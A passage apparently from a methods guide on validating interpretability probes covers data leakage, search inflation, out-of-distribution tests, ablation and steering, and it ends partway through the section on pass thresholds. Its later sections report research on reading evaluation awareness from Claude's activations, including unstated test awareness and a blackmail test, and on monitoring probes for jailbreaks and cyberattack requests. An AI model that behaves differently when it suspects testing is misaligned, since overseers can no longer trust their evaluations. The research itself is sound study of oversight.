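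Leakage can also lower a score. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports both effects in its own first version. One probe compared two replies using the difference Δ between their activations, and the data contained every pair twice, as Δ and as −Δ. Since

w · (−Δ) = −(w · Δ),

a probe that gets one copy right automatically gets the other right. Its accuracy was 84.5%. A second probe judged replies one at a time, and 74% of its test replies had their partner in training, from the same conversation but with the opposite label. The probe tended to repeat the partner's label and was right only 21.75% of the time.

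A leaky score is therefore no use for choosing a layer either. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports an accuracy at layer 8 of 0.244 when such pairs were split and 0.56 when they were kept together.

The remedy is to assign whole groups of related examples, rather than individual examples, to the training or test set. To form the groups, the researcher lists everything that examples might share, such as an author, a film, a template or a source document. If one review shares an author with a second, and the second shares a film with a third, all three belong in one group. When such chains connect most of the collection, the researcher has to drop some linking examples or decide which relation matters for the claim. After the split, no group should have members in both sets.

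Some duplicates are hard to anticipate. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports AUROCs close to 1 in a control designed to contain no meaningful signal. The cause, found by comparing the stored numbers, was identical activations in different folds. Grouping the duplicates in the same fold fixed the problem.

Grouping sometimes changes almost nothing, but the only way to find out is to run the grouped split. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tested probes for errors in a model's reasoning, and grouped and ordinary splits gave AUROCs within 0.003 of each other on all five models.

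### Test items that give away the answer

A grouped split does not help if the way the examples were built reveals their labels, because the same clue appears on both sides of the split. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports such clues in data used to score explanations of SAE features.

In one common test, called fuzzing, a language model receives an explanation such as "praise in film reviews" and a short text with some tokens marked, and answers whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Neuronpedia, a public website about the features of language models, stores the results of many such tests. Most of its texts for GPT-2 are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of those that activate the feature, the strongest activation is on the ninth token. A rule could therefore answer "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, without using the explanation.

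Another public dataset, from OpenAI, tests whether GPT-4 can use an explanation of a neuron to predict how active it is on each token. The files list the five texts that activate each neuron most first, so a rule can predict activity on those five from their position.

| Data | Rule that ignores the explanation | Rule's score | Language model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, 500 GPT-2 features | Is the middle token marked? | 0.979 | 0.838 |
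| Neuronpedia, 500 GPT-2 features | How many tokens are marked? | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, 12 Gemma features | How many tokens are marked? | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| OpenAI, 400 GPT-2 neurons | Is this one of the first five texts? | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The Neuronpedia scores are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on texts that activate the feature and the accuracy on texts that don't. The OpenAI scores are correlations.

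The 0.979 is uncertain because Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from code whose exact version is a guess. If the marks on inactive texts were in random places, the rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models. The counting rule's 0.969 is better evidence because it doesn't depend on where those marks are.

Chen also found ordinary leakage in delphi, an open-source package for these tests. The code resets its random-number generator to the same state before drawing the examples used to write an explanation and again before drawing the test examples. As a result, for every feature, the model that wrote the explanation already had access to 10 of the 50 test examples. Chen does not estimate how much this overlap raises scores.

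A formula limits what any rule that reads only the marks can achieve:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + TV).

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest amount by which the probability of any property of the marks differs between active and inactive texts. For example, if 90% of active texts and 10% of inactive texts have exactly two marks, and the marks differ in no other way, TV is 0.8 and the best rule scores 0.90. If the marks have the same distribution in both kinds of text, TV is 0 and no rule based only on the marks can do better than guessing.

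None of this proves that the language models relied on the clues. When three of them judged 11 active texts with the middle token unmarked, they still accepted 9, 9 and 10. Chen then had another model score 49 features on Neuronpedia's texts and on newly cut texts without the position clue. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73, and a preregistered test did not show that the clue had changed the ranking. But the average score fell from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's texts to 0.331 on the new ones. The new texts also differed in length and composition, so removing the clue may not account for the whole drop.

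A scorer trained on such data can learn the clues. A small model that Chen trained on Neuronpedia's texts scored 0.526 on new features, and a copy trained without explanations scored 0.438. A threshold on an explanation's score therefore means little unless the report also gives the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation.

### How a search finds a winner by luck

Suppose a network has learned nothing about a concept, and a researcher tests a probe on each of its 32 layers. The test has a 5% false-pass rate. If the layers were independent, all 32 would fail with probability 0.95³², or 0.19, so the chance of at least one false pass would be

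1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81.

The researcher may also try four token positions, five ridge penalties and three wordings of the concept. That makes 1,920 combinations, and if they were independent, a false pass would be almost certain.

The scores of real layers are correlated. If all 32 layers always gave the same result, the researcher would in effect be running one test, with a false-pass rate of 5%. The rate for a real network usually lies between 5% and 81%, depending on how strongly the scores are correlated.

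Requiring several neighbouring layers to pass protects less against lucky scores than it would if the layers were independent, because their scores are correlated. Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, measured this on Boltz-1, a protein model with 48 layers. They shuffled the labels within each protein, used the same shuffle at every layer, and checked how often three consecutive layers all passed at the 5% level. This happened in 12–17% of shuffles, compared with fewer than 1% expected for independent layers. Requiring five consecutive layers lowered the rate to 4–7%, but another network might need a different number.

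A search also inflates the score itself. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, studied six models of electrical brain recordings. They defined the selection penalty as

π = (highest test score of any layer) − (test score of the layer that did best on validation data).

The average penalty was 0.034 and the largest 0.191. In 9 of 36 cases, choosing the layer on test data changed whether the chosen layer beat the output layer. The penalty doesn't measure luck alone, because it can never be negative and it also increases when the validation data favour a layer that really is worse.

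In language models, the inflation can be smaller. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) chose layers on validation data for 12 models and found an average gap of 4.3% between validation and test scores, with a maximum of 14.1%. The best few layers scored nearly alike, so the choice among them hardly mattered. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) estimated an inflation of at most 0.010.

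### Two ways to account for the search

The simpler way is to choose a probe on the development set and score it once on the confirmatory set. The researcher first divides the groups between the two sets, then compares layers, positions, penalties and wordings by cross-validation within the development set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses its layer this way, using only training data and keeping paired examples in the same fold. The researcher then fits the chosen probe to the whole development set, fixes the threshold, and scores the probe on the confirmatory set. Because only one probe is scored there, the result needs no correction for the 1,920 combinations.

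This uses up labels that could have helped to fit the probe. With few labels, the researcher can instead search all the data and work out how well the same search would do by luck:

1. Run the whole search on the real labels and record the best score.
2. Shuffle the labels in a way that respects the groups, and give every layer and setting the same shuffled labels.
3. Run the whole search again, including the choice of position and penalty, and record the best score.
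4. Repeat the shuffle and the search, say 999 times, and compute the Monte Carlo p-value from the best null scores.

Using the same shuffled labels for every layer preserves the correlation between layers, so the researcher doesn't have to estimate it. The best scores are the right comparison because searching more layers makes a high score more likely by chance. Suppose the best of 32 layers classifies 62 out of 100 balanced reviews correctly. A single useless probe would do that well about 1% of the time, but the best of 32 independent useless probes would do so about 29% of the time.

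A thousand searches can be quick with a ridge probe, because the held-out predictions are Πy, where y is the list of labels and the matrix Π depends only on the activations, the folds and the penalty. Braun therefore computes Π once per layer and reuses it for every shuffle, though each additional penalty needs its own matrix. For 2,000 examples, 24 layers and 1,000 shuffles, Braun estimates that the shuffling stage takes seconds on a laptop.

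*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) applied both methods to the same search, which tested whether demographic groups that answer surveys differently also have different activations in the language model Mistral-7B. Robbani measured the rank correlation between the groups' distances in survey answers and their distances in activations at 1,089 locations. Of these, 1,024 were attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. After shuffling, the best head still reached a correlation of 0.34 to 0.46 in the highest-scoring 5% of searches, depending on which attributes defined the groups.

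The real best scores were higher than these for all six pairs of attributes. For groups defined by race and religion, the best head scored 0.45, with a p-value of 0.0155. But when Robbani chose the head on one part of the data and scored it on another, the correlation was only 0.21 to 0.32. Researchers can use the best-score null distribution to test whether a search beat chance, but they need data outside the search to estimate the strength of the relation. A threshold such as "correlation above 0.4" should therefore apply to the confirmatory score.

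Repeating the search also requires every step to be automated. If a researcher reads the probe's mistakes and rewords the concept, no program can redo that step for 999 sets of shuffled labels. In that case, the reviews that prompted the rewording belong in the development set.

### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation uses every example for both selection and testing, but never in the same round. The researcher divides the groups into, say, five outer folds. For each outer fold, they run the entire search on the other four using a separate inner cross-validation, then fit the best configuration to those four folds and score it on the outer fold. The average of the five scores avoids the inflation caused by picking the best layer on test data.

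*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used a similar design to predict whether a model's code would pass its tests. It drew 50 random 80/20 splits and chose the layer and penalty using only the training part of each. The average AUROC was 0.881, or 0.842 after removing the linear effect of prompt length from the activations. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657.

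These splits balanced the labels but didn't group related problems, so they could appear in both the training and test sets. Choosing layers in an inner loop doesn't prevent this leakage. The 50 test sets also overlap, so the spread of their scores doesn't measure how much the result would vary with a new collection of problems.

The average score across the outer folds measures the search procedure rather than any single probe, because the search may select layer 14 in one fold and layer 21 in another. If the researcher then repeats the search on all the data to get a final probe, that probe has no held-out score of its own. Nesting also does not help if the researcher looks at the average, rewords the concept and starts again.

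### Naming the data that a pass covers

Even a flawless split tests the probe only on more data of the same kind. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished three things that a probe can learn. Noise predicts the labels only in the training examples, so ordinary held-out data reveal it. Spurious correlations hold throughout the original data source but not elsewhere, while the true signal also holds in data from other sources.

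They trained probes on the open model Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful intent in users' requests. An early version of the data had a spurious correlation of this kind, because only the harmless examples included questions. Any random split would have left that clue in both halves. The researchers noticed it because one of the best SAE features for the task responded to question marks. They then cleaned the data.

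They then built a second test set of 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests) and different ways of making a harmful-looking request innocent, such as asking only for synonyms. The readouts differed mainly on this new data. A linear probe on the activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on the original kind of data and 0.999 on the new kind. Probes that used a small number of SAE features were also nearly perfect on the original data but distinctly worse on the new data. Training linear probes on an SAE's reconstructions instead of the activations lowered AUROC by 0.0018 on ordinary test data and by 0.048 on the new data.

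The linear probe's success there doesn't carry over to every change of data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 13.69% of attacks in short prompts and 99.13% in very long ones. Averaging probably dilutes the signal, since a 100-token request is only 1/9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt. A probe that learned which tokens to weight most heavily missed 9.98% in short prompts and 87.88% in very long ones. Adding long prompts to its training data reduced its miss rate on the long prompts to 1.34%, but made training 22 times as expensive.

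In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answers were reliable. They score a probe 1 if it ranks answers as well as sorting them by true quality would, and 0 if its ranking is random. The table shows results for short answers from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Data used to train the probe | Simple probe on a middle layer | Two-layer probe on attention patterns | No probe, only the model's probability for its answer |
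|---|---|---|---|
| The same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Several other datasets, some for the same task | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset for the same task | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets for a different task | 0.35 | −0.27 | 0.57 |
| One dataset for a different task | 0.32 | −0.36 | 0.57 |

On familiar data, the two probes are tied and both beat the method that needs no training. In every other row, both do worse than that method, and one probe does much worse than the other. The relation between activations and correctness had changed, but the activations still contained the information, since linear probes fitted separately to each dataset did well.

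Some probes still work when the data changes. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a probe for a model's errors in matching names to facts still outperformed the model's own confidence on all six models when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of distracting material changed. With two changes at once, it still did so on five of the six.

A reported pass should therefore state what kind of data the probe was tested on. A test on short prompts could support the claim that a probe "detects requests for cyberattacks in English prompts of under 10,000 tokens from this source", but "detects requests for cyberattacks" would be too broad. If the claim extends to new sources, the researcher can hold out whole datasets in turn. *Latent Undertow* (2026) does this with the probe's cut-off fixed beforehand, because adjusting the cut-off to each new dataset would test the probe together with a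 calibration step that its users might not have. The held-out datasets also have to stay out of the search. A researcher who picks the layer that works best on long prompts needs other long prompts for the confirmatory set.

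## Testing whether the readout tracks the intended concept and whether the network uses it

A readout can score well on a clean split and on data from new sources, and beat every baseline, yet still track the wrong concept. For example, a probe meant to detect sentiment could detect genre instead and still score well if comedies get most of the praise and horror films most of the criticism on every website sampled. The researcher has to separate genre from sentiment to find out which one the probe tracks.

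### Examples on which the concepts disagree

In this invented example, genre and sentiment agree in 85% of the reviews, meaning that the review praises a comedy or criticises a horror film, and disagree in the other 15%. Three very different probes could then have the same overall accuracy.

| What the probe follows | Accuracy where the concepts agree | Accuracy where they disagree | Overall accuracy |
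|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment only | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Mostly genre, some sentiment | 90% | 37% | 82% |
| Genre only | 96% | 4% | 82% |

Reviews in which genre and sentiment conflict are the clearest test, but a random sample of 100 would contain only about 15 of them. The researcher therefore has to search for harsh reviews of comedies and enthusiastic reviews of horror films, and set a separate pass threshold for them. The second probe classifies only 37% of these reviews correctly, which is worse than guessing, because genre usually outweighs sentiment in its predictions.

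Probes for evaluation awareness, which are meant to detect whether a language model treats a prompt as a test, have the same problem. Benchmark questions tend to have a recognisable layout, such as lettered options, while real requests are messier. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separates layout from context with a 2×2 design, using a language model to rewrite prompts into benchmark format. Its results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct suggest that a linear probe's accuracy may reflect the layout rather than recognition of a test. The paper covers only one model and uses stand-in datasets for some kinds of prompt.

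A researcher can also build the probe from matched pairs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts that share a task and match in style, length and topic. In each pair, one prompt presents the task as a request for help and the other presents it as a test. The paper argues that this matching makes the probe unlikely to capture unrelated features. Matching does remove length and topic as shortcuts, but the test versions explicitly mention a benchmark or test, so the probe may only detect that a text mentions testing. Trying the probe on requests from real users who want help designing a benchmark, and on tests that never mention testing, would help to check this.

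### How far correlated features can carry a probe

The problem is easier to measure in image networks, because a researcher can see where the object is in the picture. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes on ResNet50, a widely used image network, to detect 148 kinds of object. They trained each probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues then trained a second probe for each object without showing it the object. For horses, they ran the first probe on more images without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as containing one. The second probe learned to separate these false positives from ordinary images without horses, so it could learn to detect features such as pasture or fences, but not horses. When they tested both kinds of probe on whether the object was present, the standard probes averaged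 81% and the deliberately misaligned ones 74%, where guessing would get 50%. Correlated features alone therefore gave about three quarters of the standard probes' advantage over guessing.

This doesn't prove that the standard probes relied on those features to the same extent. As evidence that they did, the paper reports an average cosine similarity of 0.62 between the two probes' directions, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet". But the second probe was trained on images selected using the first. Any meaningless noise in the first probe's direction would have skewed the selection towards images that matched it, and the second probe would have learned the same noise. The 0.62 therefore probably overstates how much the two probes share through real correlations.

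A more direct test is to put the object against an unusual background. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random images that didn't contain the object. Over five repeats, the standard probes' accuracy fell from 0.829 to 0.551, barely better than guessing. Probes that had also learned from outlines of the objects fell much less, from 0.633 to 0.590, and were then more accurate than the standard probes.

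Pasting a cut-out horse onto a street breaks the usual pairing of horses with pasture, but it also creates edges and lighting that the network rarely encountered in training, which may explain some of the drop. A probe trained on pasted images would show how accurately the concept can still be read from the network's activations, and the standard probe's 0.551 could be compared with that result.

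The paper also proposes two alignment measures, which rate a probe by what it responds to. ResNet50's activations form a grid over the image, so a probe's score is a sum of contributions from different places. One measure is the share of the positive contributions that fall on the object. It was 0.161 for standard probes and 0.231 for those trained with outlines. These values need a baseline too, because if the objects fill 16% of the average image, a probe whose evidence is spread evenly over the image would also get about 0.16.

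The other measure tests whether the probe ignores changes that leave the object in place, such as a new background or a mirror image:

R = 1 − average of |w · Δh| / ‖Δh‖.

Here w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and Δh is the change in the activation. R is 1 if the change has no effect on the probe's score. Standard probes had an R of 0.938 for new backgrounds, but a random direction would have an R of about 0.997 even though it detects nothing. This is because the activations have about 100,000 entries for images of the usual size, and in a space that large a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given change. A threshold on R is therefore useful only if the report also sets a threshold on accuracy and gives the R of random directions.

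### Scores on neighbouring concepts

A researcher who has labels for several concepts can test every probe on every concept. A probe for sentiment should predict sentiment well and tense no better than chance. This test works only if the test data contain all combinations of the concepts. If nearly all the positive sentences are in the past tense, even a perfect sentiment probe will predict tense better than chance.

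Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated such data from a set of grammar rules. They labeled each sentence for voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other), and could control how strongly two of these labels were correlated in the training data. They used 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing, and studied two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

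Linear probes passed the test because they were accurate on their own concept and near chance on the others. They remained reliable until the correlation between two concepts in the training data exceeded about 0.5. Some correlation is therefore tolerable if the training data include enough examples that break it.

For SAE features, which have no intended concept, the researchers used a disentanglement score. For each feature, they estimated how much it helps to predict each of the K concepts and converted these amounts into shares p₁ to p_K. The score is

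D = 1 + Σ p_j log_K p_j.

A feature that helps predict only sentiment has a D of 1, and one that is equally useful for every concept has a D of 0. The SAEs scored high, so most features were specific to one concept. However, predicting a concept as well as possible generally took about ten features. A single feature labeled "positive sentiment" may therefore be specific to that concept but capture only part of it.

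### Information that the task does not need

A readout can track the intended concept without showing that the network uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with networks that learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one version only on sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task, and another on the same number of sentences in mixed tenses. Guessing the tense would be 50% accurate, but in one design a probe was 82.79% accurate on the first version and 82.93% on the second.

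Most of that accuracy came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on a different task. In a related experiment with randomly initialised word vectors, accuracy fell from 82.48% to 61.4%. These networks are tiny by current standards, but a modern language model also starts any new task with much information that the task may not require.

Testing for use requires an intervention on the activation. With a probe direction w of length 1, the two basic ones are

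ablation: h′ = h − (h · w)w,

steering: h′ = h + αw.

Ablation sets the activation's component along w to zero. Steering adds a chosen amount α of the direction. In both cases, the network continues its computation from the modified activation h′, and the researcher compares its output with the original output.

### Steering and its side effects

If the sentiment direction is correct and the network uses it, adding it to the activations for a neutral review should make the continuation more positive without changing its tense or topic. Most steering studies measure only the intended effect, but Mueller and colleagues also measured the effects on other concepts. They took the SAE feature most correlated with each concept, set it to five times its highest normal value, and used probes on the final layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept changed.

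The intended concept moved in the expected direction, but many other concepts moved too. The researchers divided the size of the intended effect by the sum of all effects on other concepts. They call this ratio selectivity, but it is unrelated to the selectivity measured with control tasks. Averaged over features, it was between 0.25 and 0.84 across models and SAE designs. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. If each value, such as "past tense" or "fantasy", counts separately, that sum covers seven to nine other values, and the average side effect would be about half the size of the intended one. That is still far from what the disentanglement scores suggested.

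Steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (an R² of 0.98 or more), which suggests little interference between them. Each feature affects several concepts by itself. Part of this may come from the measurement, since a final-layer probe for sentiment could respond to a change in domain even if the tone of the output stayed the same. Reading or classifying the model's output would show whether the tone had changed.

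Strong steering may also push activations far outside their usual range. TCAV, a gentler test, calculates how an infinitely small step along w would change the output and reports the share of inputs for which the output would increase. In *Probing the Probes*, a step along the "dog" direction raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, versus roughly 50% for most unrelated classes.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) show in *α-TCAV* why TCAV scores near 50% are hard to interpret. TCAV counts a tiny positive effect as a full vote and a tiny negative one as none. If a concept has almost no influence, small changes in the probe's training examples can flip many votes. More examples make the probe's direction more stable, but the score may still vary. Schnoor and colleagues propose replacing each vote with a smooth function of the effect, so that an effect near zero counts as about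 half a vote. With or without this change, a TCAV threshold should come with a minimum effect size.

When a readout is in English, researchers can steer the model by editing the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this while Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet. According to the description of its activation, the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the original activation. With strong enough steering, the model stopped using "rabbit", but the intervention worked only about half the time and some endings were odd.

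The new description contained the word "mouse", so steering may just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference between the two versions. This increased odd answers more than steering with a random direction did, which supports the claim that the model uses the information about rewards. But the result is narrow because the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear to be reproducible through the public version of the model.

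### Ablation and the refitted probe

To test whether BERT uses properties such as part of speech, *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2020) erased them from the model's activations and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. How well a probe could decode a property did not correlate with how much erasing it harmed word prediction.

Many later studies use a simpler version that removes only the probe's direction. They treat a large drop in performance as evidence that the network depends on the concept, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that neither conclusion follows, because the concept usually remains after that direction is removed.

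Suppose an activation has two entries that both hold the concept's value y, so h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first. Ablating that entry leaves (0, y). The old probe then fails, but a new one can read y from the second entry. If the network uses the first entry, its performance collapses even though the concept is still available. Its performance doesn't change if it uses the second, even though it depends on the concept completely.

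To test whether this happens in practice, Jiang trained small networks of five designs on three tasks. The networks had to track whether a string has contained an odd number of ones so far (parity), how deeply brackets are nested, or a sequence of rearrangements of three objects. Four training runs per combination gave 60 networks. Jiang then removed one probe direction from each network's activations and fitted a new probe to the altered activations. In 58 of the 60 cases, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. For one design on the bracket task, the new probe was still perfect even though the network had lost nearly a third of its performance.

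Jiang therefore used the same kind of erasure as Elazar and colleagues. The procedure fits a probe, removes its direction, and repeats this on what remains until no linear probe does better than chance or it has removed 100 directions. Removing many directions can damage a network regardless of what they represent, so Jiang also removed the same number of random directions as a control.

On parity and the rearrangement task, removing a single direction had reduced the networks' above-chance performance by at most 4.9%, so the concept had seemed unnecessary. Removing the whole set reduced it by between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and design, while removing random sets reduced it by at most 3.9%.

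Jiang's refitting check makes some of these results less conclusive. In 12 of the 15 combinations, the procedure reached its limit in at least some training runs before probe accuracy fell to chance. One design lost 97% of its performance on parity while a new probe was still 86% accurate. Because the concept was still present, by Jiang's argument the drop doesn't show that the network needed it.

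In the three remaining combinations, the erasure was complete, at least for linear probes. The Mamba-2 design lost 97% on parity and 98% on the rearrangement task. The Mamba design lost an average of 46% on parity, but the result varied widely between training runs, and one network lost nothing. That network could evidently solve the task without a linearly decodable copy of the answer at that layer.

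Erasure is harder in larger networks, which can store a concept in more places. Jiang tested two pretrained language models with 130 and 160 million parameters, far smaller than current frontier models. Even after removing up to 256 of 768 directions, readout accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases. On parity, removing these directions reduced the models' performance by 89% and 71%, while removing random directions reduced it by 1% and 2%.

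The refitted probe determines how to interpret an ablation.

| New probe after ablation | Network's performance | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| At chance | Falls much more than with random directions | The network needs something in the removed directions, possibly the concept |
| At chance | Stays the same | The network does not need the concept in linear form at this layer |
| Still accurate | Falls much more than with random directions | The network is sensitive to these directions, but may not need the concept |
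| Still accurate | Stays the same | Nothing about whether the network needs the concept |

The first row is worded cautiously because erasure can remove too much. If sentiment and genre are correlated, erasing dozens of directions that predict sentiment will also remove some information about genre, and a comparison with random directions can't reveal this. The researcher should also measure how well a new probe can decode genre after the ablation, and whether erasing genre instead does as much damage. A concept may also survive in a non-linear form that no linear probe detects.

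The third row covers the first section's example threshold for use, which required that removing the sentiment probe's direction change the output at least 15 percentage points more often than removing a random direction. Passing it would show that the direction affects the output, which is evidence that the network uses it. Claiming that the network can't judge reviews without representing sentiment would require the evidence described in the first row.

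Jiang also found that the layer where a probe works best is a poor guide to where ablation has the largest effect. In the 160-million-parameter model, probes for bracket depth were most accurate at layer 11, but removing a single direction did the most damage at layer 7. A researcher who chooses a layer by probe accuracy and runs ablations only there may miss the effect.

### When nobody can label the concept

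All these tests require labels for the concept or a task that depends on it, but nobody can label whether Claude believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead made changes that should raise or lower this belief and checked whether their readout changed as expected.

Researchers sampled 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and generated a description of the activation at each one. A language model then judged whether each description indicated awareness of being tested. The researchers counted a whole transcript as aware if the model judged that at least one description did. Two of them checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the model on 97%.

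| Change | Prediction | Result | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests instead of real use | More transcripts count as aware | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, against 4% of real coding transcripts | The descriptions reflect benchmark format |
| Steering towards or away from "this is a test" | More or fewer count as aware | As predicted on all six evaluations | The descriptions reflect the added direction, whatever it means to the model |
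| Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic | Fewer count as aware | Equal or lower on all 11 evaluations, with several differences within the noise | Rewriting also removes the benchmark format |

On seven of the ten evaluations above 5%, the model never said in its responses that it might be in a test. If the descriptions are right, someone reading only the responses would have missed this awareness in all seven.

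The researchers treat the 4% as an approximate noise floor, but it comes from 2 of 50 coding transcripts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation at 6% is therefore not clearly above the floor, and counting the evaluations above 5% makes the evidence look more precise than it is.

Both transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so they help distinguish a readout of "the text is about testing" from a readout of "the model believes it is being tested." In both, the readout followed the topic. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens. A larger set of real conversations about evaluations would be a useful test, as would real requests written in benchmark format.

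Steering addresses the format problem because it leaves the prompt unchanged. However, the researchers obtained the steering direction by comparing a prompt that announced a test with a similar one that didn't. They then added it at every layer, including the one they were reading, so a working readout ought to detect it. This shows that the descriptions are sensitive to a direction associated with tests, but can't show that the direction amounts to a belief. Each change has a weakness, but no single alternative in the table easily explains all three results.

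On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the readout found less awareness of being tested than the model expressed in its responses, so the readout's figure was almost certainly too low. The researchers attribute this mainly to sampling. If awareness appears in a stretch of 100 tokens, 50 randomly sampled tokens will almost certainly include part of that stretch in a 1,000-token response, but will miss it about 60% of the time in a 10,000-token response. Sampling isn't the whole explanation, because even descriptions of tokens right next to the model's remarks about being tested did not mention awareness.

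### Direction, difference and level

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that their measure is relative. A reading of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. They acknowledge that their rule of counting a response if any one of 50 tokens qualifies is arbitrary. Checking 200 tokens per response would probably give a higher reading for the same model and prompts.

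This evidence can support a threshold on direction, such as "steering towards awareness must raise the reading on all six evaluations". If the readout were unrelated to the steering, and the reading on each evaluation were independently as likely to rise as to fall, all six would rise with probability 1/64. The evidence can also support a threshold on a difference, such as "the reading must fall by at least 10 points when prompts become more realistic", if the number of sampled tokens is the same and the responses are of similar length. Differences between separate evaluations are less reliable because one may produce much longer responses than another, and sampling will then detect less of the same awareness in the longer responses.

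A threshold on the readout's level has no such support. Anthropic's reported 26% for SWE-bench Verified doesn't establish that the model recognised about a quarter of the problems as tests, and a reading below 5% doesn't justify declaring an evaluation trustworthy. The blackmail test shows that the readout can miss awareness that the model states outright, so a low reading is poor evidence that the model was unaware.

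## Deriving a pass threshold before seeing the deciding data

A score that could support the claim still needs a pass threshold. The threshold can be based on the scores of useless readouts, the score of the strongest baseline, the noise in the labels, the errors that users can tolerate, or convention. These sources can give very different thresholds for the same probe.

### A high quantile of the null scores

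A researcher can set the threshold at the 95th percentile of a null distribution, so that a readout unrelated to the concept passes about 5% of the time. This method doesn't require anyone to judge what counts as a good score.

A threshold set at the 95th percentile of a useless probe's accuracy drops as the test set grows. On 100 balanced reviews, that accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points, so the threshold is about 58%. On 10,000 reviews, the standard deviation is half a point, and an accuracy of 51% is enough to pass. That score is probably not luck, but the relation between the probe's output and the label may be too weak to matter.

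Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction in a language model's activations that separates cases where the model gives up a correct answer after the user objects from cases where it keeps it. To pass, a direction needed an AUROC at least two standard deviations above the mean of 20 shuffled-label scores. As a second condition, the AUROC also had to be at least 0.70.

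A threshold based on null scores is an estimate. In Aamir and Bin Adil's code, changing the order of the questions moved it by up to 0.02. Setting it at the mean plus two standard deviations also assumes that the null scores are roughly bell-shaped. The researchers used this type of threshold to scan about 30 layers, but when they applied it to hundreds of attention heads, it rejected real signal because the null scores of individual heads had heavy tails. For the heads, they added a percentile taken directly from 200 shuffles.

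### A margin over the strongest baseline

Requiring a readout to beat the strongest baseline by a set margin, such as "at least 0.05 above the best word-counting model", tests a specific rival explanation, in this case that word counts alone account for the readout's score. The passing score also rises automatically when an easy dataset raises the baseline's score. The usefulness of the margin depends entirely on how good the baseline is and how far its score is below the maximum.

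Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) made this margin their main statistic in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*. Their probe estimates from a model's activations whether a text breaks a written rule, such as one on data protection. With each of 11 datasets held out in turn, the probe's average AUROC was 0.728, the same as that of a model that only counts words. But the probe was 0.26 ahead on compliance cases and 0.32 behind on legal questions. The researchers report that it missed the criterion they had set beforehand for beating simple baselines.

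Some baselines score too high for any probe to beat them by the required margin. On one public benchmark in the same study, the word-counting model had an AUROC of 0.982, so no probe could beat it by more than 0.018. A rule that required a margin of 0.05 would fail every probe on that benchmark, whatever the network had learned.

Other baselines are so weak that even a probe that does no better than guessing can beat them. In *Before the Choice*, a probe had to pick the right one of six candidates in both of two paired scenarios. It did so for 2.0% of the pairs, slightly less than the 2.8% expected from guessing, but still beat a baseline that got none right. The study had required the probe to beat four baselines at once. One of them, which used the text and the model's choice, got 19.5% right, so the probe did not meet the criterion.

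### A share of what the labels allow

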